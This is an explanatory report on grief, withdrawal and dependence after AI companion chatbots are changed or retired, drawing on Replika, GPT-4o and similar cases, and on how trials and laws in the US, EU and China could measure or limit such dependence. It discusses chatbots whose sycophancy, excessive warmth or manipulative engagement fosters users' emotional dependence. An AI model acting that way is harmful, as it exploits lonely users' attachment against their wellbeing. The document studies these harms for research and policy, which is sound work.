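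Someone who loses a chatbot companion may also grieve for it. The table shows the expected course of each reaction, by analogy with drugs and bereavement. Researchers have not yet tested these predictions.

| Reaction | When it starts | How it develops | If the chatbot returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Within hours or days, and strongest at the usual times of use | Peaks early and fades over days or weeks | Eases quickly |
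| Return of the original loneliness | Over days or weeks | Settles near its level before first use and stays there | Eases gradually |
| Grief | At the loss, or when the company announces it | Comes in waves for weeks or months | Eases if the person accepts it as the same companion |
| Disappointment | At once | Fades as the person finds a replacement | Ends, though the person may trust the company less |

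A single measurement three days after the loss could not distinguish these reactions. Researchers need repeated measurements over at least a couple of months. They also need to know how lonely the person was before using the chatbot, so that they can tell whether the original loneliness has returned. Few studies have that information.

### Two ways to estimate the effect of a change

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure the same outcome many times before and after a change, project the earlier trend forward, and compare the projection with what happened. If t is the number of weeks since the change (negative beforehand) and D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, the model is

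distress = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × t + error

Here b is the trend before the change, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A positive c with a negative d means distress jumped and then faded.

A difference-in-differences comparison adds people whom the change did not affect. If A stands for the affected group's average score and U for the unaffected group's, the estimate is

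(A after − A before) − (U after − U before)

Suppose a companion app has two characters and withdraws one at the start of week 5. In the same week, newspapers report that a teenager has died after months of talking to a rival company's chatbot. Researchers have weekly distress scores, from 0 to 100, for users of each character.

| Week | Affected users | Their earlier trend, projected | Unaffected users | Their earlier trend, projected |
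|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 30 | |
| 2 | 41 | | 31 | |
| 3 | 42 | | 32 | |
| 4 | 43 | | 33 | |
| 5 | 56 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| 6 | 54 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| 7 | 51 | 46 | 38 | 36 |
| 8 | 49 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the affected users' average distress score rose 11 points, from 41.5 to 52.5. But their distress was already rising by a point a week. In the interrupted time series, which accounts for this trend, their scores were 12, 9, 5 and 2 points above the projected ones, an average of 7.

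That estimate still includes the effect of the news story. The average among unaffected users also rose, by 7 points, from 31.5 to 38.5, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 11 − 7 = 4 points. The weekly excess falls over the month, from 6 points to 5, 3 and then 2.

Even 4 points could be too high, because the subtraction assumes that the news upset both groups equally. If the affected users were lonelier to begin with and the news upset them twice as much, it would account for 12, 8, 4 and 0 points of their distress, and withdrawing the character would have added only about 1 point on average. Similar trends in weeks 1 to 4 make the comparison more believable, but they can't show that both groups would react to a shock in the same way.

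This problem is common because news about harm often causes the change that researchers want to study. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company altered or ended people's use of an AI companion, and finds that safety concerns or regulation led to 15 of them.

### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let users who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

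De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. The estimate is 15 points when the comparison is another Replika update, in June 2023, after which the share fell by 4 points.

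The comparison with 2022 controls for seasonal changes in mood, and the comparison with June shows that users don't react this way to every update. Neither can separate the effect of the removal from that of the Italian order and the publicity around it. The number of posts also rose from 93 a day to 374. Many people may have come to the forums only to complain, which could raise the share of negative posts even if no regular member felt worse. Following the same accounts before and after the removal would have avoided this problem.

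Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, which means much of the reaction was ordinary anger from paying customers. The researchers read 100 posts that their software classified as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

Negative posts remained unusually common almost every day until the end of February, when the data stop. That was more than three weeks before Luka offered to restore the old companions, so the study can't show whether users' distress eased when they got them back.

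In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas re-examined the Replika removal and also studied OpenAI's switch to GPT-5. The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance |
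| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Share of posts about attachment and loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The 25-point rise for Replika is more than twice the 11-point rise in the earlier analysis of the same event, so the size of the effect probably depends heavily on which posts researchers include and how they classify them. The rise for ChatGPT could be smaller because users had advance notice, or because most people use ChatGPT for other things. The study measured language rather than clinical symptoms. De Freitas also expects keen forum members to react more strongly than the average user.

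### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users objected, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

Fewer than half of the complaints were about lost companionship. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 from the week after its release and found that at least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. That is still far more than the 1.8% of all ChatGPT use that involves emotional engagement, a figure the study takes from a 2025 analysis by Chatterji and others. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) from the campaign to keep GPT-4o.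 Other users complained that OpenAI had removed a tool they had spent months learning to use, or argued that paying customers should be able to choose their model.

Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts record in detail why people wanted to keep the model. But people who didn't mind losing it had no reason to use the hashtag, so none of these counts can measure what share of GPT-4o's users suffered.

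The sequence of removal, return and retirement resembles stopping and restarting a drug, so it could have been far more informative. If researchers had collected weekly scores from the same GPT-4o users throughout, they could have checked whether distress rose in August, fell when the model returned and rose again in February. They would have had to allow for two complications. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, so the service users lost in February was not quite the one they had got back in August. OpenAI also announced the retirement two weeks in advance, so some distress probably began before 13 February, and counting those weeks as part of the "before" period would make the increase look too small.

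### Closures and other disruptions compared

Do and colleagues describe a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023 after about a week's notice. Most described the loss as both emotional and technological, often as a kind of death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The shutdown of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, left families to deal with their children's distress and the technical problem of keeping the robot running. These accounts show how people experience a shutdown, but without a comparison group they can't show how much distress it adds.

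Do and colleagues therefore ran an interrupted time series analysis on 19 of their 30 cases, including closures, model changes and new restrictions. They used 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To account for outside events, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Software checked each post for signs of distress.

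| Sign of distress in posts | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

These changes are modest. If 1% of posts had contained suicidal expression before a change, about 1.1% would afterwards. The odds of stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate the increase would disappear after about 15 days, just beyond the end of the study. That would fit withdrawal or disappointment better than lasting grief, but the odds may also have fallen because upset users left the forums.

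The effects on users seemed to depend on how the company handled the change. When it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a time, the immediate rise in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger. When it removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship, the rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger. Both estimates are uncertain because there were only 19 cases.

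The choice of cases probably makes disruptions look worse than they are. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was evidence of a negative reaction, so they measured distress after events they had chosen partly because users were upset. The classifiers could also misclassify talk of a companion's "death" as a sign of the writer's own state of mind.

### What happens when people agree to stop

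Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking people to stop using a chatbot and deciding at random who stops for how long. Economists developed this method to study social media, by having people deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Such experiments have found that a break can increase the time people spend with others offline and improve their wellbeing.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness, followed this design. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break to make the expected result harder to guess and to reduce the difference in dropout between groups. Because nobody in the comparison group was using AI on the first day of the break, the trial could not measure first-day withdrawal.

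The study could also have missed a short reaction later in the first week. The researchers found no effect on emotional state, but they analysed surveys from about three, seven, ten and 14 days into the break together, so distress that peaked on the second day and faded by the fourth would barely have changed the result. Participants also reported their mood in short daily surveys, which would be the best place to look for such a reaction.

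An average can also hide people who do badly without AI. When the 14-day group described in their own words how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of answers mentioned an improvement and 42.3% mentioned little or no change, but 8.8% described worse or mixed experiences.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded reactions closer to when they happened. The researchers asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to stop using language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Participants were frustrated, put tasks off and accepted lower standards in their own writing. One compared the experience to living without a dishwasher. Some also felt clearer about their work and prouder of it.

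This is practical reliance, and the researchers deliberately left relationships with chatbots out of the study. The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common such reactions are. The diary would still suit a study of people who use companion chatbots, because it records when an urge comes and what triggers it. Those details could help distinguish an urge felt alone late at night from one felt just before a deadline.

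Zhao and colleagues offered people a fixed $40 a week to take a break from a chatbot. Researchers could instead offer randomly chosen payments of $20 to $200 a week, to include people who use a chatbot for company and would hate to give it up. If the people who agreed only at the higher payments suffered more during the break, results from those who accepted less would underestimate withdrawal.

### Gradual removal and staggered retirement

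Companies will keep retiring models, and they could do it in ways that let them learn how to reduce the harm. In late 2025, Character.AI gradually removed open-ended chat for users under 18, first limiting them to two hours a day and then ending their access. But all of these users faced the same schedule, so nobody can tell whether the limit made losing access easier. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users called the ban "absolute hell". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that broad age restrictions mattered most to those who had come to rely on chatbots to cope.

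A company could randomly assign consenting adults to lose access to a companion chatbot either at once or over four weeks. For the four-week group, it should reduce the minutes available each day without changing the companion's personality. Replika's users could still open the app after the 2023 update, but some described their companions as "cold" and "hollow" and felt rejected. Making a companion a little colder every week might prolong that experience.

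Warning people also seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people who knew an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those for whom it ended suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps users to be able to restore the old version. In an experiment with 320 companion users, De Freitas and colleagues asked about half to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Among these users, the average mourning score was 51 out of 100 for those who could not restore the old version and 39 for those who could. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found in forum posts that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship themselves found more closure. These findings could both be right,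 because a button that restores the companion gives people what they want, whereas a vague hope that the company will relent may keep them trying for months. Companies should therefore tell users when a decision is final.

Retiring a model in stages would help researchers distinguish distress caused by losing it from distress caused by news that breaks at the same time. Suppose a company randomly divides a model's users into four groups, which lose it in weeks 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with two weeks' notice. If losing the model causes distress, distress should jump four times, in a different group each time. An upsetting news story in week 3 would raise distress in all four groups at once. However, users in the later groups would hear about the retirement from others and might become distressed early, which would make the effect look smaller.

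The number of people a trial needs depends on how many users are affected and how strongly. If distress scores have a standard deviation of 20, a trial needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in average distress. But if losing the model raised distress by 30 points in 2% of users and did not affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, and the trial would need about 17,400 people per group to detect it. Researchers should therefore also count the people whose distress becomes severe.

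### Is grief evidence of dependence?

People grieve for parents, friends and pets without being addicted to them, so grief over a lost companion chatbot is not in itself evidence of dependence. But it does seem to differ from a customer's disappointment. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things, the users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika (both scored 75 out of 100), but to mourn Replika more. They expected to mourn a pet even more (75, against 64 for Replika).

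Grief and withdrawal can look alike in users who lose a chatbot. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning after the switch to GPT-5 and asked to have the old model back. That reaction could be either one, and restoring the model would probably relieve both.

How people used a chatbot before losing it, and what they did afterwards, is better evidence of dependence than grief alone. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made it seem distant, the user grieved and then stopped using it entirely. That person may have been dependent earlier but was able to stop. By contrast, Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a single mother who considers herself married to a companion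 that runs on ChatGPT. She was working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. Needing professional help to get down to eight hours is much stronger evidence of impaired control than sadness at a model's retirement.

| What researchers could check | More likely with dependence | More likely with grief alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | Failed attempts to cut down, with harm to sleep, work or friendships | Use that the person could limit |
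| When distress is worst | At the usual hours of use | At reminders, such as an anniversary or a saved message |
| What brings relief | Any sufficiently warm chatbot | Only the old companion, or time |
| During a short outage | Panic and repeated attempts to log in | Little distress, because the companion will return |
| Three months later | Better sleep and more time with people than during use | Daily life much as it was during use, with some sadness |

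None of these checks is decisive. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people move their companions to other platforms to preserve the relationship, so researchers would need to find out whether someone who switched wanted the same companion or just any company. Someone can also be both dependent on a chatbot and grieving its loss.

Outages are useful for measuring dependence because they interrupt access without ending the relationship. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, disrupted ChatGPT. OpenAI could have compared how often people tried to reconnect if they usually chatted at that time of day with how often people tried if they usually chatted at other times. It would have needed to analyse people who use ChatGPT for companionship separately, because a programmer with a deadline would also keep trying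 to reconnect.

A randomised trial could separate grief from withdrawal more directly. Among adults who had agreed to give up a companion chatbot, half would stop at once and half would reduce their daily time over four weeks. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also get a planned farewell and a copy of their conversations. Cutting down slowly should mainly ease withdrawal, and the farewell should mainly ease grief. If the farewell helped a lot and cutting down slowly helped little, most of the distress was probably grief. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to say goodbye, so their trial can't show whether a farewell helps.

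## From measurements to release decisions and legal duties

Withdrawing a chatbot can distress the people who rely on it, so a company should look for signs of dependence before release and decide in advance how the results will affect the launch. Drug regulators have long made such decisions and have several options between approving a product and banning it.

### How drug regulators act on evidence

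Scheduling restricts how a drug may be supplied, and labelling warns doctors and patients of its risks, as the 2020 boxed warning on benzodiazepines did. If the FDA thinks a label is not enough, it can require a risk-management programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy. Under the programme for esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, patients can use the drug only in a certified clinic, where staff watch them for at least two hours in case they become heavily sedated or feel detached from reality.

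The FDA can also require studies after approval. In 2013 it told makers of long-acting opioids to study addiction and other risks of long-term use, years after many of these drugs had gone on sale.

Withdrawing a product from the market is the last resort. In June 2017 the FDA asked the drug company Endo to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, and Endo withdrew it. Endo had changed the tablet to make it harder to crush and snort, but later data showed that many people who abused it had switched to injecting it, which spread infections. A change meant to make a chatbot safer could also move the harm elsewhere, for example if a daily time limit led people to open second accounts.

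Most of these actions have a workable chatbot equivalent.

| Action on a drug | Chatbot equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Age limits, or romantic personas for adults only | The company has to check ages |
| Labelling | A notice giving the measured rate of dependence | Users may ignore it |
| Risk-management programme | Long-term memory and intimate personas off by default; daily limits | Users can move to another app |
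| Required studies | Staged release to random groups, with a year of follow-up | Enough users must agree and keep replying |
| Withdrawal | Rollback to an earlier version | Attached users may be distressed |

Chatbots have no equivalent of a prescription, because no doctor decides whether a chatbot suits a particular person or checks on them a month later. Rolling back a model can be much faster than recalling a drug. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But a company that has published a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, can't recall the copies.

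### Which updates need a human trial

A company could run automated tests on every update and reserve human trials for changes that could plausibly affect dependence. If it ran a 12-week trial before every update, it would release very few.

| Change | Evidence needed before full release |
|---|---|
| Better coding or fewer factual errors, with warmth and sycophancy inside the range already tested in people | Automated tests |
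| Warmth or sycophancy outside that range | Human trial |
| New long-term memory, voice, persona or unprompted messages | Human trial of the whole app, with the feature on and off |
| Opening the product to teenagers | Separate evidence on teenagers |
| Urgent repair of a dangerous fault | Automated tests, then a human study alongside the release if the repair also changes warmth or memory |

The company should compare each update with the last version it tested in people. If it compared each update only with the one before, ten updates could each make the model 0.05 warmer on Kirk and colleagues' scale, adding up to 0.5, without any single change looking large enough to need a trial.

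The burden of proof can follow the same division. When a change calls for a human trial, the company should have to show that any added dependence is below a limit. For other updates, a regulator who wants to delay the release should have to give a reason, such as a cluster of reports.

### How much added dependence to accept

No trial can show that an update adds no dependence at all, so somebody has to choose a margin, δ, for the largest acceptable increase. One way is to start from the benefit. Let B be the smallest benefit that would justify the update, measured as the extra share of users who become clearly less lonely. Let w be the number of people who must benefit for each extra person who becomes dependent. Then

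δ = B / w

If B is 4 percentage points and w is 5, then δ is 0.8 points. The company would have to show both that the lowest plausible benefit is at least 4 points and that the highest plausible increase in dependence is below 0.8 points. An update with no demonstrated benefit would fail, however little dependence it added. That would be an obstacle for warmer models, because Kirk and colleagues found that, on average, a month with a warm model benefited emotional health no more than a month with a cold one.

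Choosing w is a moral judgement. Someone who loses a job because of a chatbot is harmed far more than most people gain from feeling less lonely, which is a reason to set w high. But a higher w makes the margin stricter, and a strict margin may be impossible to test. If 3% of very lonely users become dependent on the current version, a trial needs about 5,600 people per group to test a margin of 0.8 percentage points. With w at 20, the margin falls to 0.2 points and the trial needs about 90,000 people per group.

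An independent panel that includes clinicians and chatbot users should set B and w before anyone sees the results. It should also set a maximum margin that no benefit can raise, because the people who become dependent may not be the ones who feel less lonely.

### Working through a warmer update

Suppose a company with 40 million adult users plans to make its chatbot warmer. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, the current version scores +0.20 and the update +0.45, close to the +0.5 at which attachment peaked in their trial. Both versions comply with the company's policy in 97% of automated tests. The company has never tested a model scoring above +0.25 with people, so the update needs a human trial.

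The company recruits 18,000 very lonely adults and randomly assigns them in equal numbers to the current version, the warm update or a toned-down update at +0.30. The trial lasts 12 weeks, and its main endpoint is impaired control with resulting harm. The panel has set B at 4 points and δ at 0.8.

| Result after 12 weeks | Current version | Warm update | Toned-down update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became dependent | 3.0% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
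| Highest plausible increase | | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Became clearly less lonely | 20% | 26% | 25.5% |
| Lowest plausible benefit | | 4.7 points | 4.2 points |
| Decision | | Fails on dependence | Passes both tests |

The warm update may not meet the panel's requirement of at least five people helped for each one harmed. The company could object that it helped 6 people in 100 and harmed 0.9, a ratio of almost seven, but the data are also compatible with a benefit of 4.7 points and an increase in dependence of 1.4 points, a ratio of about three. The company has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty counts against the update. The toned-down update gives nearly the same benefit with much less risk.

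If 5% of the company's users are very lonely, that is 2 million people. The warm update would make about 18,000 more of them dependent. The best estimate for the toned-down update is 2,000, though the number could be as high as 12,000. The company therefore releases the toned-down update to a random 1% of adults, then 10%, then everyone, and keeps a comparison group on the old version for as long as it can. Teenagers stay on the old version until the company has separate evidence about them.

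The panel also decides in advance which findings would reopen the decision:

- The increase in dependence exceeds 0.8 points at any later check.
- Reports of dependence per user-month double while unrelated complaints stay level.
- Clinicians report a cluster of cases in a group that the trial left out.

Suppose that after nine months the increase among very lonely users has grown from 0.1 to 1.0 points. The company stops giving the update to new users, turns long-term memory off by default and reviews the evidence with the panel. If they decide to roll back the update, the company should give existing users notice and move them gradually. A fault that puts lives at risk would justify an immediate rollback.

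### California's laws

No law in force requires a company to follow a procedure like this, but several require parts of it. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition seems broad enough to cover ChatGPT, though JCOTS notes concerns that the exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

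Under SB 243, an operator must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, it must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals its chatbot made and which protocols it used.

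The law limits the report to these items, so it can't include a measure of dependence or the number of users. Without the number of users, nobody can tell whether a rise in referrals reflects more distress, better detection or more customers. A draft would have required operators to count how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide and to submit to regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law requires neither.

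In September 2026 California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Of the US state laws described here, SB 1119 comes closest to requiring a test before release. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to minors before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the official digest on CalMatters (2026). The assessment must summarise any evaluations of each harm the law covers, and independent auditors must check that the operator complies. The digest does not mention human trials or a rate of dependence, and the assessment covers only minors.

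The legislature also made the audits less public as the bill progressed. Under an earlier version, the attorney general would have received every audit report and published an annual summary from 2028. Under the final version, the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents and researchers may never learn what an auditor found.

### Other US states and the FDA

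JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 in June, so the total depends partly on which laws one counts. Most of these laws require a crisis protocol and notices that the chatbot is not human.

Some state laws also limit how chatbots keep people talking. Washington's law bars manipulative engagement techniques with minors, including building romantic bonds, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Washington's and Oregon's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares them with California's. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon also requires annual filings and lets people sue, and similar laws in Idaho and Nebraska take effect in July 2027. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*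 (2026) reports that Tennessee chose to commission a study of chatbot regulation.

New York's new law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 broad categories of unsafe features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general will run a website for complaints (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. A company could comply with every ban without finding out how many teenagers can't stop using its chatbot.

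Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters.

The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. Software intended to treat depression is a medical device, but the agency usually does not review general wellness apps or general-purpose chatbots that people use for comfort. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorised any. It can ask the maker of such a device for clinical evidence, and makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. It has no general rule requiring companies to measure dependence on chatbots.

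Stanford HAI's *Request for Public Comment* (2025), researchers' response to an FDA consultation, proposes requiring companies to offer a separate version of their chatbots for therapy, which regulators could hold to a higher standard. That would help people who choose the therapy version, but a lonely person who starts by asking for recipes would probably stay on the ordinary version.

### The European Union and China

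The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A company could include emotional dependence in its assessment, but the Act does not require it to estimate how often dependence occurs.

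China's rules address dependence most directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, sets out the main duties:

- A provider must not flatter users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships.
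- When it finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them prominently that the content comes from AI. It must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user's life is clearly at risk, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- It must not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

A provider must file a safety assessment when it launches a service, adds related features or changes the service significantly through new technology. It must also file one when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers hours of use, users' ages, complaints and how the provider handles crises. If the provider finds a major safety risk, it must act, for example by restricting features or suspending the service.

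The Chinese rules therefore have release triggers, a duty to watch for dependence and a way to stop a service. They require a provider to spot dependence in individual users, but not to estimate how much of it the product causes. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to suspend the service matters much more to a large company than a fine of that size.

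| Law or regulator | Measurement of dependence | Reporting of crises | Notices and design limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Annual referral counts and protocols, from July 2027 | Yes |
| California SB 1119 | Risk assessment for minors, from July 2027; the digest sets no measure of dependence | Alerts to parents | Yes |
| New York's 2026 law | No, it bans features instead | Public complaints to the attorney general | Yes, from January 2027 |
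| Oregon and Washington | No | Annual filings in Oregon | Yes, from January 2027 |
| FDA | Possible for a product it reviews as a device | Deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | Depends on the device |
| EU AI Act | No specific duty | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | Yes |
| China | Signs in individual users, but no rate | Contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Yes |

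### The case against drug-style approval

Requiring approval before release would be expensive. A large company can afford a trial with thousands of participants, but a start-up with 50,000 users might not survive the expense, and the market could end up with only a few big firms. Regulators could partly address this by setting a threshold, as China does, and by letting companies that use the same underlying model share a trial. Small companies would still need some oversight, because an app with 50,000 users could be much riskier per person than ChatGPT.

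Delaying a release also harms people. In the invented example, the toned-down update would make about 110,000 very lonely users clearly less lonely, and a six-month wait would postpone that improvement. Staged release reduces this harm because some users get the update while the company is still collecting evidence. But it also exposes those users before the company knows about slow-onset harm, so it suits a modest update better than a new kind of companion.

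A strict approval system could also push people towards worse products. If approved chatbots became cold, some users would switch to foreign apps or run a downloadable model with no safeguards. The panel should therefore count the loss of a helpful chatbot as a harm when it sets the margin.

Frequent updates are the strongest practical objection, because a regulator that took ten months to approve each one would always be judging an outdated model. Letting one trial cover a range of warmth scores would help, but this assumes that two models with the same score affect people in the same way, which is unproven. Companies should test this assumption by occasionally running a human trial on an update that the screen would have let through.

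Free speech law is another problem, especially in the United States. JCOTS notes that courts may treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech and that the First Amendment also protects the right to listen. A rule requiring companies to get official permission before releasing a chatbot that says "I missed you" would invite a legal challenge. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the social media law that California passed alongside SB 1119. The group said the law defined addictive features so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media.

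JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content. That works for late-night notifications, time limits and easy exits, which a regulator can regulate without judging what the chatbot says. It works less well for warmth, which depends largely on what the chatbot says. For adults, a cooler default with a warmer option would leave the choice to the user, and JCOTS suggests something similar for intimate features. But the people most prone to dependence may be the first to choose the warmer option, so the company should measure dependence under that setting too.

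The evidence linking particular features to harm across the population is still thin, as JCOTS acknowledges. Critics could reasonably say that regulators would be enforcing rules based on guesses. JCOTS argues that waiting also has drawbacks, because voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed and a lack of data delayed action. It suggests reviewing any new reporting rules after a year to see whether they produce useful information.

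A lighter scheme could meet many of these objections. Large companies would register their assessments before release, give independent auditors and researchers access to data, and run human trials when an update met one of the triggers. They would not need permission to release an update, but a regulator could pause it if the company had skipped a required trial or missed its margin. Most updates could then go ahead without delay. But the regulator could act too slowly, as with tramadol, so the law should set a deadline for responding to a failed test.

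### When the company measures its own product

A company that sells subscriptions may profit from the users who find it hardest to leave. It also decides which version to test, what counts as harm and which results to publish. Even without fraud, these choices can make a product look safer than it is. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot each add exactly as much dependence as the margin allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests all ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and anyone who saw only the successful trial would be misled.

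Drug companies also pay for trials of their own products. The FDA reduces the conflict of interest by reviewing the data itself, and it can inspect trial sites. Under a similar arrangement for chatbots, the company would have to register every trial, including the endpoint and margin, before it starts. An outside team would assign participants to groups and analyse the results, and the company would have to publish them even if it abandoned the update.

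Independent audits help only if the auditor can examine outcomes. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policies could approve every document without learning whether any users became dependent. The auditor also needs automated access to the version of the model that users see. Stanford HAI points out that companies often don't provide this access. It also wants companies to disclose which classifiers they used and how they consulted clinicians.

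An auditor that a company chooses, pays and can dismiss may lose that client if it reports bad news. An April 2026 version of SB 1119 would have required California's attorney general to set independence standards for auditors and open a public channel for complaints, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Neither provision appears in the digest of the final law. A state could instead charge companies a fee and assign their auditors itself.

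Stanford HAI proposes a single trusted evaluator, modelled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's face recognition tests, in which companies submit their software and the institute tests all of it in the same way. This approach would suit automated tests of chatbots. To measure dependence, the evaluator would also need to recruit people and follow them for months, which requires clinicians, long-term funding and legal access to usage records. Few governments have such a body, and JCOTS says that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee even an ordinary chatbot law.
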